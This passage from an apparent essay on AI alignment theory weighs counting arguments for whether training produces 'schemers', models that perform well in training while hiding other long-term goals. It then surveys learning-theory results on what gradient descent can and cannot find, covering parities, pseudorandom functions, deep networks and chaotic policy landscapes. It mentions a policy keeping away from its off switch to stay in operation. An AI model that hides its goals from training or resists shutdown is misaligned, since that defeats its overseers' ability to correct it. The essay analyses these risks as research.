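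The parody also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more of the bad functions. Belrose and Pope report that wider networks usually generalise better and never worse, as long as engineers scale the starting weights and step sizes to suit the width.

Neural networks can represent functions that fit the training data but fail on new data, so a limit on what they can represent doesn't explain why they generalise. Tom Goldstein and colleagues showed this by adding a term to the loss that rewarded a network for failing on a separate set of examples. The resulting networks were nearly perfect on the training data and no better than chance on new data. In one comparison, they scored below 53% on a two-way test where ordinary SGD reached 98.5%. Their weights were often close to the ones SGD found, so ordinary training avoids bad solutions even when they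 are nearby.

### How much does the parody prove?

The parody shows that the strict argument is invalid, because the same steps lead from true premises to a false conclusion. Belrose and Pope think it defeats the hazy argument too. A network can overfit in many ways and still do well in training, so the same hazy reasoning would have given serious weight to overfitting, and that turned out to be wrong. They put the probability that scheming arises spontaneously in future systems at perhaps 0.1% or less.

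In a reply, Carlsmith accepts that hazy reasoning would have given overfitting serious weight, but does not see this as a mistake, because overfitting was a reasonable worry before the evidence came in. Belrose and Pope themselves cite a standard textbook from 2006 that warned of it. Carlsmith returns to Bob, whose town now has a thousand Chinese restaurants, a hundred Mexican ones and a single Indian one. It also has a thousand cinemas, a hundred golf courses and one escape room. If we learn that Bob went golfing last week, we know that a guess based on the number of cinemas was wrong, but we have learned little about where he eats.

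This analogy understates the connection between the two cases. Bob's tastes in sport and food may be unrelated, whereas overfitting and scheming both depend on which solution SGD finds among those that fit the same data. The failure of the counting argument for overfitting should therefore lower our confidence in the one for scheming. How much depends on why networks don't overfit, as Carlsmith also argues. If SGD is biased towards models with some property that generalising networks have and schemers lack, the evidence counts strongly against scheming. Carlsmith asks what that property could be. Simplicity is an obvious candidate, but some people think schemers are simpler.

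Belrose and Pope describe deep learning as strongly biased towards networks that generalise as humans want. One commenter objected that this can't be the mechanism, because training's bias has no direct connection to what humans want. When a network generalises badly, engineers guess what was missing from the data, add it and train again. Over time they have become good at predicting what training will do.

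An overfitted adder gives wrong answers when tested on new problems, but a schemer would give right answers on any test it believed was part of its training. Good results on held-out data are therefore direct evidence against overfitting but much weaker evidence against scheming. The safety researcher Steven Byrnes argues that a model able to scheme could perform well in training with nearly any goal, whereas the CoinRun agents were far too simple to scheme, so their goals had to show in their behaviour.

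### The principle of indifference

Belrose and Pope trace both counting arguments to the principle of indifference, under which we should give every possible outcome the same probability unless we have a reason to think some are likelier. The principle works for coins and dice, but they point out that people make coins and dice to behave that way. If we instead gave the same probability to every angle at which a falling die could end up, we would expect dice to come to rest on their corners quite often. If we divided the outcomes only into "it happens" and "it doesn't", the principle would give every event a probability of 50%.

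Bertrand's paradox, which *counting arguments in ai safety* applies to AI goals, makes the problem precise. Draw a triangle with equal sides inside a circle, so that its corners touch the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line between two points on the circle. The chance that the chord is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how we choose it:

- If we pick its two endpoints at random on the circle, the chance is 1/3.
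- If we pick a random point along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles, the chance is 1/2.
- If we pick the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle, the chance is 1/4.

Each method treats some quantity as uniformly random, and we can't say which answer is right without knowing how the chord was drawn. A count of AI goals has the same problem, because its result depends on how we describe the goals.

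A commenter replied that the choice of description hardly matters, because goals friendly to humans will occupy a tiny part of the space under almost any description unless we write friendliness into it ourselves. The essay's author answered that evolution has produced legs again and again, even though only a tiny fraction of the DNA sequences that would produce an animal at least as intelligent as a mouse would produce one with legs. We don't know how hard it is to build a selection process that favours friendliness as reliably. The author still thinks counting provides some evidence, but that the evidence is weaker the less the count reflects how training works. Belrose has since allowed that "no evidence" could mean a negligible amount.

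Carlsmith replies by asking what should replace indifference. If we know only that one of a town's thousand residents is a murderer, it seems sensible to give each resident a probability of about one in a thousand. Belrose answers that a detective would do better by using whatever else is known, such as which groups commit more murders. Spreading probability over people also makes sense because the detective cares about convicting the right person. Goals have no comparable natural unit, so we have no basis for deciding whether "wants paperclips" and "wants steel paperclips" are one possibility or two.

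The philosopher Michael Huemer has proposed restricting the principle of indifference to the variables that explain the others. This could rescue the counting argument for schemers. If a model stores a goal in one place, and that goal explains its behaviour, we may be indifferent over goals without being indifferent over behaviours, and the parody fails. Belrose and Pope reject Huemer's view, and they also deny that goals explain behaviour in this way. They regard talk of goals as a way to summarise patterns of behaviour, and think a separate "goal slot" would be an inefficient design that SGD is unlikely to produce. Carlsmith is unconvinced, since people book flights because they want to go to New York, and a model could represent its goals just as explicitly.

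### Functions, programs or weights

Hubinger objected that the parody counts the wrong things, and used a line-fitting puzzle to explain why. Suppose a few data points lie on a straight line. If there were only one way to implement the line, we should apparently expect memorisation, because a program that memorises the points can give any answers elsewhere. Hubinger thinks that premise is wrong. A huge number of programs draw the same line, because we can take the shortest one and add comments or other material that has no effect.

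Suppose, for example, that every program is 200 bits long and there are ten data points. A program for the line needs 20 bits for its instructions, slope and intercept, and never reads the other 180. A memorising program needs 20 bits for its instructions and 80 to list the ten values. The remaining 100 bits determine its answers on all other inputs.

| What we count | Straight line | Memorised points |
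|---|---|---|
| Functions | 1 | 2¹⁰⁰ |
| Programs | 2¹⁸⁰ | 2¹⁰⁰ |

Memorising is favoured by 2¹⁰⁰ to 1 if we count functions, but the line is favoured by 2⁸⁰ to 1, or about 10²⁴ to 1, if we count programs. Each free bit doubles the number of programs, whether or not it changes what they compute, so more programs implement the shorter rule, which leaves more bits free. A count over programs therefore predicts that networks generalise, and the parody does not refute this kind of count.

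Programs that follow the line on inputs resembling the training data and produce nonsense on all others are a less obvious possibility than programs that memorise, but they are more numerous. If checking for the resemblance takes 10 bits, 170 bits remain free, so there are 2¹⁷⁰ such programs, about one for every thousand that simply draw the line. The risk of unwanted behaviour in new situations then depends on how many bits a program needs to recognise those situations.

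Byrnes applies the same reasoning to goals and calls counting and simplicity two sides of the same coin. The counting argument is that helpfulness is only one of many possible goals. The simplicity argument is that "the goal is" is shorter than "the goal is helpfulness", and whatever bits come next can fill the gap. Suppose that specifying the intended goal takes *g* bits, and that scheming takes *c* bits of extra machinery but leaves the goal unspecified. If any way of filling the gap gives a workable long-term goal, there are 2^(*g* − *c*) schemers for every program with the intended goal. That ratio is about a billion to one if *g* = 50 and *c* = 20, and about one to a billion if the two values are swapped.

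So counting programs doesn't settle the matter until we know whether the extra machinery adds more length than the simpler goal saves. Byrnes thinks the machinery adds little in the systems that worry people, since a very capable AI must be able to plan and deceive anyway. Carlsmith suspects that the extra reasoning matters more than the simpler goal. Byrnes also grants that deception takes more computation than honesty, which program length doesn't measure.

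The LessWrong reviewer wondered what counting still adds once we weight possibilities by simplicity. If a bent coin lands heads 600 times in 1,000 tosses, almost every possible value for its bias is wrong, but we can be confident that the true value is near 0.6. Another commenter replied that we multiply each possibility by its probability, and that unwanted goals outweigh wanted ones under every reasonable weighting. But the number of goals alone can't establish that second claim, because it is about the weighting.

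Belrose and Hubinger disagreed about whether such a weighting still relies on indifference. Hubinger started with a computer that reads random bits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. A program that needs *k* bits then has probability 2^(−*k*), so a preference for short programs follows from indifference over bits. Belrose considered this a substantial assumption about which programs are likely and saw no reason why it should apply to neural networks. Belrose "would be shocked" if the simplicity bias of networks had anything to do with Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that computes a function. Hubinger replied that program length was only a convenient way to expose the error in the parody, and that a realistic argument should use whatever distribution best describes deep learning.

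For a neural network, that means counting weight settings. Hubinger said the earlier arguments had been about this kind of counting. Critics found this hard to reconcile with the talk's claim that there is essentially one Christ, because many weight settings compute the same function. Even the small parity network described earlier, with seven hidden units, has 7! = 5,040 versions that differ only in the order of those units. An audience member at the talk had asked whether "model space" meant behaviour or weights. Hubinger answered that it could mean either, and that the two were close to matching one to one. But counting behaviours and counting weight settings can give very different results, as the line-fitting example shows.

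Turner thinks that any repaired argument would have to estimate how much of weight space leads to scheming. Researchers have measured such volumes for simple functions, but not for schemers. Belrose adds that the correct calculation would weight each parameter setting by its probability at initialisation. The calculation would then describe an actual random process, and in Belrose's view it would no longer be an indifference argument, or even a counting argument.

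Hubinger accepts that a count over functions does not work. Hubinger is willing to count over the weights of real networks instead, but says nobody understands weight space well enough to do this effectively. Belrose suggested starting from the neural network Gaussian process, a mathematical description of the functions that an extremely wide network computes when its weights are random. Hubinger agreed that this was the right sort of count, but warned that it is hard to draw conclusions about anything like deception from such a low-level description. Belrose had not seen anyone try this approach for scheming.

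## Position two: networks can represent functions that gradient descent does not find

Even a careful count over weight settings would include settings that gradient descent never reaches from an ordinary initialization. The clearest examples are settings that compute the parity of many input bits. Gradient descent doesn't find them because the gradient is nearly the same whichever parity is the target.

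### How little the gradient reveals about a parity

Suppose a network has to learn a randomly chosen one of the 128 parities of the seven valve sensors from examples. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the possible readings, because at least one sensor counts for only one of them, and flipping that sensor changes whether they agree. If each answer is written as +1 or −1, their correlation, meaning the average product of their answers, is therefore zero. With *d* sensors there are 2^*d* parities, all uncorrelated with one another.

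Now take a single weight. If the loss is half the squared error, its slope with respect to that weight is

average of *g*(*x*)*p*(*x*) − average of *g*(*x*)*h*(*x*),

where *x* is a reading, *p*(*x*) is the network's output, *h*(*x*) is the right answer and *g*(*x*) is the rate at which the output changes as the weight increases. Only the second average depends on the target. It is the correlation between *h* and *g*, and a single function *g* can't correlate strongly with many functions that are uncorrelated with each other. By a version of Pythagoras's theorem, the squares of its correlations with all the parities add up to at most the average of *g*². The average squared correlation is then at most that amount divided by 2^*d*.

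Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues state the bound for all the weights together. Let *H* be the family of possible targets, and let *G*² be an upper limit on the average of *g*², summed over the weights. If the targets are mutually uncorrelated, then at any fixed setting of the weights

variance of the gradient ≤ *G*² / |*H*|,

where the variance measures how much the gradient changes when a different member of the family is the target. For parities |*H*| = 2^*d*, so the informative part of the gradient has a typical size of at most *G*/2^(*d*/2).

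| Inputs | Possible parities | Informative part, as a share of *G* |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 128 | 9% |
| 30 | 1.1 billion | 3 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 50 | 1.1 × 10¹⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁸ |

With 50 inputs, the informative part of the gradient is smaller than the rounding error of ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, about 6 × 10⁻⁸. Sampling error becomes a problem with far fewer inputs. Averaging the gradient over *m* random examples leaves a random error of roughly *G*/√*m*, so the informative part stands out only once *m* reaches about 2^*d*, or about one example for every possible reading.

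The bound holds for any architecture. A bigger network may have a larger *G*, but each extra input doubles the number of parities, so size soon stops helping. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues add that a gradient method needs exponentially many steps to learn a random parity if its gradients contain even a tiny error.

### Learning from averages

The computer scientist Michael Kearns had found the same obstacle in the 1990s, in a more general form. A statistical-query learner, in Kearns's terms, works only with averages of chosen quantities over all examples, each accurate to within a set tolerance, and has no access to individual examples. Gradient descent on the average loss works like this, because each step uses only average slopes. Kearns proved that such learners can't learn parities efficiently. Gaussian elimination can learn them efficiently because it treats every example as a separate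 equation.

Malach, Yehudai and colleagues (2021) show in *The Connection Between Approximation, Depth Separation and Learnability in Neural Networks* that statistical queries can do a little better than guessing on a family of functions if and only if there is a list of features, fixed in advance and of reasonable length, such that for each function, some weighted sum of the features does a little better than guessing. No such list exists for the parities.

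Gradient descent can also fail when the functions in a family are slightly correlated. *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning* defines cross-predictability as the average squared correlation between two functions drawn independently from a family. If it is tiny, gradient descent on large batches with slightly noisy gradients fails from any starting weights. For parities that depend on exactly *k* of the inputs, cross-predictability is roughly one divided by the number of such parities. With 50 inputs, there are 19,600 parities of three inputs and about 1.3 × 10¹⁴ parities of 25, so the method can learn parities of three inputs but has no realistic chance of learning parities of 25.

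These figures assume that every reading is equally likely and that examples are independent, and they can change with other data. *The informativeness of the gradient revisited* (Takhanov, 2025) extends the variance bound to families that are only approximately independent. These include Learning with Errors, a problem about noisy linear equations on which new encryption standards rely. At realistic sizes, the variance is around 10⁻⁸⁰⁰ if the inputs are uniformly random, but it can be much larger if they are confined to small numbers. Some recent attacks convert the problem into that form before training a network on it.

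The order of the examples can also matter. Cornacchia, Mikulincer and Mossel (2026), in *The Benefits of Temporal Correlations*, study examples that follow a random walk, so that each differs from the previous one in at most one sensor. If the answer changes, the function must depend on the sensor that flipped. They prove that a network with one hidden layer can learn from this if its loss compares successive answers. For a function of *k* sensors, with *k* fixed, the number of examples needed grows roughly in proportion to the total number of sensors *d*. With independent examples, gradient methods need a number of steps that grows like a power of *d*, and the power increases with *k*. Training with large batches and standard losses gains no such advantage from the random walk. An agent usually receives observations in sequence, each similar to the last, so bounds for independent examples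 may exaggerate how hard policies are to learn.

### One fixed parity

The variance argument applies only when the target could be any member of a large family. It doesn't explain why one particular function should be hard to learn, since a network could start out computing that function. Yet ordinary networks also have difficulty learning the full parity, a single function that depends on every input.

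Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, explain why gradient descent fails to learn parities in ReLU networks with one hidden layer and starting weights drawn from a normal distribution. The gradient is close to zero at nearly every setting of the weights. They add a little random noise to each step, as theorists often do, and the weights then drift almost as they would with no gradient. The number of steps needed to make progress grows exponentially with the number of inputs the parity depends on. The constants in the proof are loose, and with typical settings the theorem applies only to parities of several hundred inputs or more.

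Whether gradient descent can find a function can depend on how the starting weights are randomly chosen. *Learning High-Degree Parities* (Abbe, Cornacchia and colleagues, 2024) proves that a similar network learns the full parity perfectly if every weight in its first layer starts at exactly +1 or −1, chosen at random. In one version a single step is enough. With *d* inputs that are also +1 or −1, a hidden unit's sum is *d* − 2*D*, where *D* is the number of inputs whose sign differs from that of their weight. Whether *D* is odd or even determines the parity, so every hidden unit starts with the answer in a form that the next layer can extract. Random changes of about 1/*d* to these weights do no harm, but the paper proves that the network cannot learn the parity at all from bell-curve starting weights.

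### Pseudorandom functions

Gradient descent fails to learn parities, though Gaussian elimination learns them easily. Pseudorandom functions should be hard for every efficient method to learn. Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali introduced them in the 1980s for use in cryptography. Each function has a short secret key, and anyone with the key can compute the function quickly. Without the key, no efficient procedure can distinguish its outputs from coin flips, even if the procedure can choose the inputs. A 128-bit key gives 2¹²⁸ functions, each of which a short program can compute.

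*The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) credits Leslie Valiant with pointing out the link with learning in the 1980s. Suppose an efficient learner could study some of a pseudorandom function's answers and then predict new ones with 60% accuracy. We could train it on answers from an unknown source, either the function or a series of coin flips, and test it on fresh inputs. Accuracy of 60% would suggest the function, and 50% would suggest coin flips. But by definition no efficient procedure can tell the two apart, so no such learner exists.

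The existence of pseudorandom functions is a standard but unproven assumption. *The Surprising Expressivity of a Single Neuron with Autoregressive Chain-of-Thought* (2026) explains that they exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The paper also shows that, if pseudorandom functions exist, even a very simple model that generates its output step by step can represent functions that no efficient method could learn from inputs and final answers alone. Training on the intermediate steps can make such problems much easier, as it does for parity.

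Neural networks can represent pseudorandom functions because they can represent anything that a computer can calculate quickly. If factoring certain large numbers is hard, a network needs only five layers of units that each take a majority vote of their inputs.

Networks may be able to learn output that only looks random. *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025) tested transformers, the type of network behind most language models, on permuted congruential generators, which produce random-looking numbers but are not cryptographic. A single model trained on several variants reached over 90% accuracy after seeing 512 numbers from a new sequence. The generators had only 16 bits of internal state, or 65,536 possible values.

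The researcher Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel has conjectured that, near a setting of the weights that computes a pseudorandom function, the loss oscillates so wildly that any gradient method gets stuck in local minima or wanders for an exponentially long time. A local minimum is a point where every small change to the weights raises the loss, although a better setting exists elsewhere.

Nobody appears to have proved or refuted this, and the evidence from parity suggests a different picture. In *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness*, Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) analyse tree tensor networks, a simplified kind of network. These networks can represent parities, but gradient descent has the same trouble learning them. The paper proves that from any imperfect setting of the weights, some path leads to lower loss without the loss ever rising. The difficulty can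 come instead from very flat saddle points, where the slope is zero and the loss falls only slowly even in the best direction. At a half-learned parity of *n* inputs, the loss falls no faster than roughly the *n*/2-th power of the distance moved. With 30 inputs, moving the weights by 0.1 would lower the loss by only about 10⁻¹⁵.

Pseudorandom functions may behave differently from parity close to a solution. Further away, the argument about parity should still apply, because two randomly chosen pseudorandom functions are almost uncorrelated. The gradient would therefore hardly depend on the key at most weight settings, and training would be unlikely to come near the region that the conjecture describes, whatever the shape of the loss there.

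### Functions that need many layers

Depth provides another way to separate what a network can represent from what it can learn. Imagine folding the interval from 0 to 1 in half, so that both ends go to 0 and the midpoint goes to 1. Two ReLU units can do this. Each further layer that repeats the fold doubles the number of peaks, so 20 layers with 40 units in all produce a zigzag with more than a million straight pieces. A network with one hidden layer has at most one more piece than it has units, so it would need about a million units to draw the same graph. Matus Telgarsky used this construction to prove that some functions are compact for deep networks but need exponentially many units in much shallower ones. (Repeated folding is also a standard source of chaos.)

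Malach and colleagues show that such results may explain very little about why deep networks work so well, because gradient descent doesn't find these functions even when the network is deep enough to represent them. They prove that, under certain conditions, gradient descent on a deep network can make progress only if some three-layer network can fit the target at least slightly better than a constant guess.

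The proof relies on the network's output varying smoothly with its weights and inputs when the starting weights are ordinary. For any one weight, the function *g* from the parity argument is therefore smooth, and a shallow network can approximate it. If the target is almost uncorrelated with everything a shallow network can compute, it is almost uncorrelated with *g* too. The gradient is then tiny, the weights barely move, and the network stays in the region where the argument applies. Telgarsky's zigzag, rounded to +1 and −1, is such a target, so gradient descent can't learn it in any reasonable number of steps.

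The theorem assumes exact gradients averaged over all inputs, smooth units instead of ReLUs, and a fixed number of inputs while the depth increases. The shallow networks in the comparison may also be enormous. The result does not cover some well-known functions that separate two-layer networks from three-layer ones, because two-layer networks seem able to fit those functions roughly. A function can also pass the test without being learnable, as the full parity does.

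The theorem applies to a policy only when no simpler policy provides any of its benefit. Suppose the best way to stay in operation is a long, intricate plan. If a simple rule such as "keep away from the off switch" provides even a small part of the benefit, the theorem does not rule out learning the full plan.

### Almost all targets, and still not enough

Yarotsky (2024), in *Learnability of high-dimensional targets by two-parameter models and gradient flow*, asks how many parameters (adjustable numbers) a model needs to learn a target. A target is a list of *d* numbers, such as the right outputs for *d* inputs, and the model has *W* parameters. Training starts from fixed parameter values and follows gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

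If *W* is smaller than *d*, there are unlearnable targets arbitrarily close to every target. Under a mild condition on the model, there is also a region in which it can't learn any target. One part of the proof uses the theorem that implies that, at any moment, two opposite points on the Earth have the same temperature and pressure. If the possible targets lie on a sphere, and the model's two parameters take the place of temperature and pressure, then at every moment of training there are two opposite targets that would have led to exactly the same parameters. The model can't be close to both, so it can't learn every target on the sphere.

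Despite this, Yarotsky proves that for any probability distribution over targets, however large *d* is, some smooth two-parameter model learns all but an arbitrarily small fraction of them. The construction divides the targets into smaller and smaller boxes with thin gaps between them, and arranges the model so that training moves towards the right box at each stage. The model is impractical because it requires an infinite series of stages, and Yarotsky proves that most models written as ordinary formulas can't achieve the same result.

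So a model can learn almost all targets even though unlearnable ones lie close to every target. Counting unlearnable functions is therefore no better a guide to training than counting schemers, unless we also know how likely each function is to be the target. The negative results don't apply to the valve controller, because its network has more weights than there are answers to get right. They would apply to a network of the same size with 30 sensors.

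### A network built to imitate any learner

In *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved a result that seems to undo much of position two. If any efficient algorithm can learn a family of functions from examples, then a neural network of reasonable size trained by SGD can learn it too, with almost the same accuracy and despite a small amount of noise. The network's starting weights don't depend on the target function, and one network can be used for every family that is learnable within a given limit on time and examples.

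The construction turns the network into a computer. Some parts carry out the steps of the chosen algorithm, and others serve as memory, which the gradient updates as each example arrives. The network can learn parities, for example, by running Gaussian elimination. SGD therefore mainly feeds data to a learning algorithm already built into the starting weights.

The method also depends on seeing one example at a time, because averaging the gradient over many examples blurs their details together. *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (Abbe, Kamath and colleagues, 2021) extended the result to larger batches, provided that the gradients are precise enough. Suppose each gradient component is limited to between −1 and 1 and rounded to the nearest 1/256. Gradient descent can then imitate any learner with batches of fewer than 32 examples. With 1,000 inputs and batches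 much larger than about half a million examples, it can do no more than a statistical-query learner, so it cannot learn parities. The theorems do not settle what happens at batch sizes in between.

This is why the result doesn't extend to ordinary networks. Engineers start training from random weights that contain no learning algorithm, and Shoshani and Shamir call the special architecture and starting weights "contrived". Their theorem about fixed parities shows that a standard network can fail to learn functions that the special one learns. Neither network can learn pseudorandom functions, because the special network can only imitate efficient learners and no efficient learner exists for those functions.

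Even so, Abbe and Sandon's theorem limits position two, because it shows that "gradient descent cannot learn parity" is false as a general statement about neural networks. A true version has to specify the starting weights, the batch size, the precision and the data. If earlier training could leave a network with something like a general learning procedure in its weights, results about random starting weights would no longer apply to what it learned next.

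### What a policy must be like for the theorems to apply

None of these theorems is specifically about flexible policies. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a related hardness result from cryptography shows that some networks are unlearnable if we assume nothing about the data. It doesn't show that practical networks of the same kind are unlearnable. *Learning to Think from Multiple Thinkers* (2026) likewise notes that hard learning problems are easy to construct from cryptography, but that the question for learning theory is whether natural problems are hard. To apply the variance argument to a policy, one has to show that the policy resembles a typical member of a large family of nearly uncorrelated functions.

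Some policies require computing parity. In the game of Nim, players take turns removing objects from heaps, and whoever takes the last object wins. If every heap contains a single object, the player to move wins exactly when the number of heaps is odd. With larger heaps, perfect play requires computing a separate parity for each binary digit of the heap sizes. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (2023) starts from the variance bound to study parity problems in reinforcement learning.

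Passwords are a more worrying case for the theorems about optimal policies. Suppose a large store of resources is protected by a 128-bit password. The optimal policy for most goals may well be to type the correct password at the first attempt. A network can easily represent this policy, since it only has to output a fixed string. But unless the training data contain clues to the password, every wrong guess earns the same reward, so the rewards don't show how to improve the guess. A count of what optimal agents could do includes everything protected by such passwords, but a trained agent may be able to reach hardly any of it. In terms of the earlier example with one easy outcome and several hard ones, *p* is practically zero for these outcomes.

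Most policies that serve different goals have a lot in common, unlike passwords or parities. For example, two navigation policies for addresses in the same street give the same directions for nearly the whole journey, so what the network learns about one address also helps with the other. If two policies each choose between two actions and agree in 90% of situations, their correlation is 0.8. The square of that is 0.64, whereas the squared correlation between parities of 30 inputs averages about one in a billion. A bound based on cross-predictability is therefore almost uninformative for such policies.

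Instrumental convergence further weakens the variance argument. If many goals call for the same first steps, the gradients for those goals should also have much in common. The part of the gradient shared across targets is useless for learning parities, but here it can teach the agent to take those first steps, even if the gradient contains little information about which goal to pursue afterwards. Position two may therefore be a stronger argument against gradient descent finding the specialised later stages of a plan than against it finding a general tendency to keep options open.

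Partial solutions to parity also do not improve accuracy. A network that computes the parity of six of the seven relevant sensors does no better than chance. Extending position two to flexible policies would require showing that partial versions of those policies are equally useless. That looks difficult for keeping options open, since a driver with half a tank of fuel can reach more places than one with an empty tank.

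## Position two, continued: chaotic dynamics and the loss of a usable gradient

Gradient descent fails on parities because the loss is almost flat. Training can also fail because the loss is far too steep, which happens when many successive steps each magnify a small change in the weights. A rule is chaotic if applying it repeatedly makes tiny differences in the starting point grow exponentially, and one of the simplest examples is a short formula.

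### A formula applied fifty times

The logistic map takes a number *x* between 0 and 1 and returns 4*x*(1 − *x*). Like each layer of Telgarsky's zigzag, it stretches the interval and folds it in half. Boué (2019) shows in *Real numbers, data science and chaos* that if we write *x* as sin²(2πα), one step of the map doubles α and discards the whole-number part.

A small error in α therefore doubles at every step. The Lyapunov exponent, the average exponential rate at which small differences grow, is ln 2, or about 0.69 per step. Two starting points that differ by one part in a million lead to unrelated values after about 20 steps. After 50 steps, a typical derivative of the value with respect to the starting point is about 2⁵⁰, or 10¹⁵. The graph of that value against the starting point is still a polynomial, so it is smooth in the formal sense, but it has more than 500 trillion humps between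 0 and 1.

### One parameter can fit any dataset

Doubling a binary number moves its digits one place to the left, so a single number can store a whole dataset. To store 0.75, 0.25 and 0.5 to two binary digits each, we write them in binary as 0.11, 0.01 and 0.10, then join their digits to get α = 0.110110, which is 0.84375 in decimal. The first two digits of α give the first value. Doubling α twice and discarding the whole-number part leaves 0.0110, which starts with the digits of the second value. Doing the same again leaves 0.10, the third value.

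In 2018 Steven Piantadosi used the logistic map to turn this trick into a smooth formula with one adjustable number. In Boué's version, value number *k* (counting from zero) is

*f*(*k*) = sin²(2^(*kτ*) arcsin √*θ*),

where *τ* is the number of binary digits stored per value and *θ* is the only parameter. With suitable choices of *θ*, Boué draws animals, produces small colour images and plays a recording of a voice saying "Hello world". Storing 1,000 values at eight binary digits each takes a *θ* with about 2,400 decimal digits. The formula learns nothing from the data, however. Boué encodes 95 daily values of a stock index, and from the next day on the predictions are random.

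Gradient descent would not find this *θ*. The slope of value number *k* with respect to *θ* is typically about 2^(8*k*), so each value changes about 256 times as fast as the one before it, and the slope of the total loss depends almost entirely on the last value. The loss has more than 10²⁴⁰⁰ dips. Following the slope in tiny steps leads to the bottom of the nearest dip, where the last value may be right but the others are as wrong as before. Any larger step lands in an arbitrary dip. Boué avoids this problem by calculating the digits of *θ* directly from the data.

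### Deep networks between order and chaos

A deep network also applies one step after another, with each layer acting on the output of the last. Poole, Lahiri and colleagues (2016), in *Exponential expressivity in deep neural networks through transient chaos*, calculated what happens to two nearby inputs as they pass through a wide network with random weights. On average, each layer multiplies the squared distance between them by

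χ₁ = σ² × average of φ′(*h*)²,

where σ² sets the variance of the weights, φ is the fixed function that each unit applies, and *h* is the sum that the unit receives. If χ₁ is below 1, the network is in an ordered phase and nearby inputs become more and more alike. If χ₁ is above 1, it is in a chaotic phase and they separate.

Poole and colleagues sent a circle of inputs through networks with large random weights, and by the tenth layer the circle had become a tangle. In the chaotic phase, the length of such a curve grows exponentially with depth. Whatever its weights, a network with one hidden layer can increase the length, measured on the same scale, only in proportion to the square root of its width. Deep random networks therefore compute functions that no shallow network of reasonable size can match.

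In *Deep Information Propagation*, Schoenholz, Gilmer and colleagues (2016) asked which of these networks gradient descent can train. The squared gradient is also multiplied by about χ₁ at each layer as it passes back from the output. Over 100 layers, it grows by a factor of about 80 million if χ₁ is 1.2, and shrinks by a factor of about five billion if χ₁ is 0.8.

They defined a depth scale, the number of layers over which the remaining trace of the correlation between two inputs falls by a factor of about 2.7. They then trained networks of 10 to 300 layers to classify images. Training worked up to about six depth scales, where roughly 1/400 of the trace is left, but they could not explain why the limit was six. The depth scale becomes infinite where χ₁ = 1, so very deep networks train only near this "edge of chaos". Dropout, which switches off random units during training, removes the edge,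 and switching off even 1% of units limited the trainable depth to about 100 layers.

*The Nonlinearity Coefficient* (2021) disputes the usual explanation that signals must be able to travel through the network. It points out that this literature never defines "signal propagation", and that shifting the data by a constant can greatly change the correlations between inputs without destroying any information. The measured link between the depth scale and successful training does not depend on that explanation, but without it the link is an empirical regularity that may not hold for other designs.

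Schoenholz and colleagues note that their theory does not cover ReLU units, but *Differential Functionalism* (2026) reports a similar effect in random ReLU networks. The slope of the output with respect to the input is almost the same at neighbouring inputs in a two-layer network, but is uncorrelated between them in a 24-layer one.

These results restrict the weights from which training can start more than the functions that it can reach. A network in the chaotic phase still trains if it is shallow enough, and engineers choose designs and starting weights that keep deep networks near the edge. (Starting deep in the chaotic phase also weakens the bias towards simple functions, which matters for the third position.)

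### Policies that act over many steps

An agent's actions affect what it observes next, so the effect of a change to its weights can grow over time even if its network is shallow. *Fractal Landscapes in Policy Optimization* (Wang, Herbert and Gao, 2023) studies this for agents with a discount factor γ, meaning that each step counts γ times as much as the one before. Let *J*(*θ*) be the total discounted cost of a policy with weights *θ*, and let λ be the largest Lyapunov exponent of the environment while that policy controls it.

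Differences between two runs grow like e^(λ*t*), while discounting shrinks their importance like γ^*t*. If λ is below −ln γ, discounting wins. If λ is above −ln γ, the theorem guarantees only that, for weights *θ*′ close to *θ*,

|*J*(*θ*) − *J*(*θ*′)| ≤ *C* |*θ* − *θ*′|^(−ln γ / λ),

where *C* is a constant. An exponent of 1 would limit how steep the objective can be. With an exponent below 1 the objective may have no slope at all, and its graph may be a fractal, with new jags at every magnification.

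For γ = 0.99, a common choice, −ln γ is about 0.01. Differences need only double every 69 steps to reach that threshold. For a system as chaotic as the logistic map, with λ = ln 2, the guarantee is extremely weak:

| Discount factor | Exponent | How much smaller a change in the weights must be to halve the bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.32 | 9 times |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 96 times |
| 0.99 | 0.0145 | 6 × 10²⁰ times |

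Wang and colleagues use an example to show that a better exponent is impossible without further assumptions. A ball's distance from the centre is multiplied by a fixed factor at each step until it hits a wall at distance 1. The cost at each step is the ball's distance from the centre, discounted by γ. If the factor is 2 and γ is 0.99, a ball that starts exactly at the centre has a total cost of 0, but one that starts a millionth to the side has a total cost of over 80 out of a possible 100. The ball's motion is unstable but not chaotic, so a positive Lyapunov exponent alone doesn't establish chaos.

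The bound describes the worst case. If every outcome has the same cost, the objective is flat however chaotic the environment is. The objective is also smooth if there are finitely many states, as in the models Turner and colleagues use for their theorems about power. It is smooth too if the task has a fixed length and differentiable dynamics, though the logistic map shows that this kind of smoothness can be of little use.

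Wang and colleagues took random policies for three simulated control tasks, estimated a direction of improvement, and plotted the objective at tiny steps along it. For a single pendulum, which is not chaotic, the plot was nearly a straight line. For the acrobot, a chaotic two-link arm, the plot grew more jagged as γ rose and had no visible trend at 0.99. They estimated an exponent of 0.43 for the acrobot at γ = 0.9. For a one-legged hopping robot, the plot was almost straight at γ = 0.8, rough at 0.9 and completely jagged at 0.99.

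Each picture shows a single line through weight space, close to an untrained policy. The costs are also sums over 1,000 steps, so where the dynamics are differentiable, the curve would look smooth at high enough magnification. Still, the pictures show that, for these policies, the slope at one point can be useless for predicting the cost a very short distance away.

### Gradients through long computations

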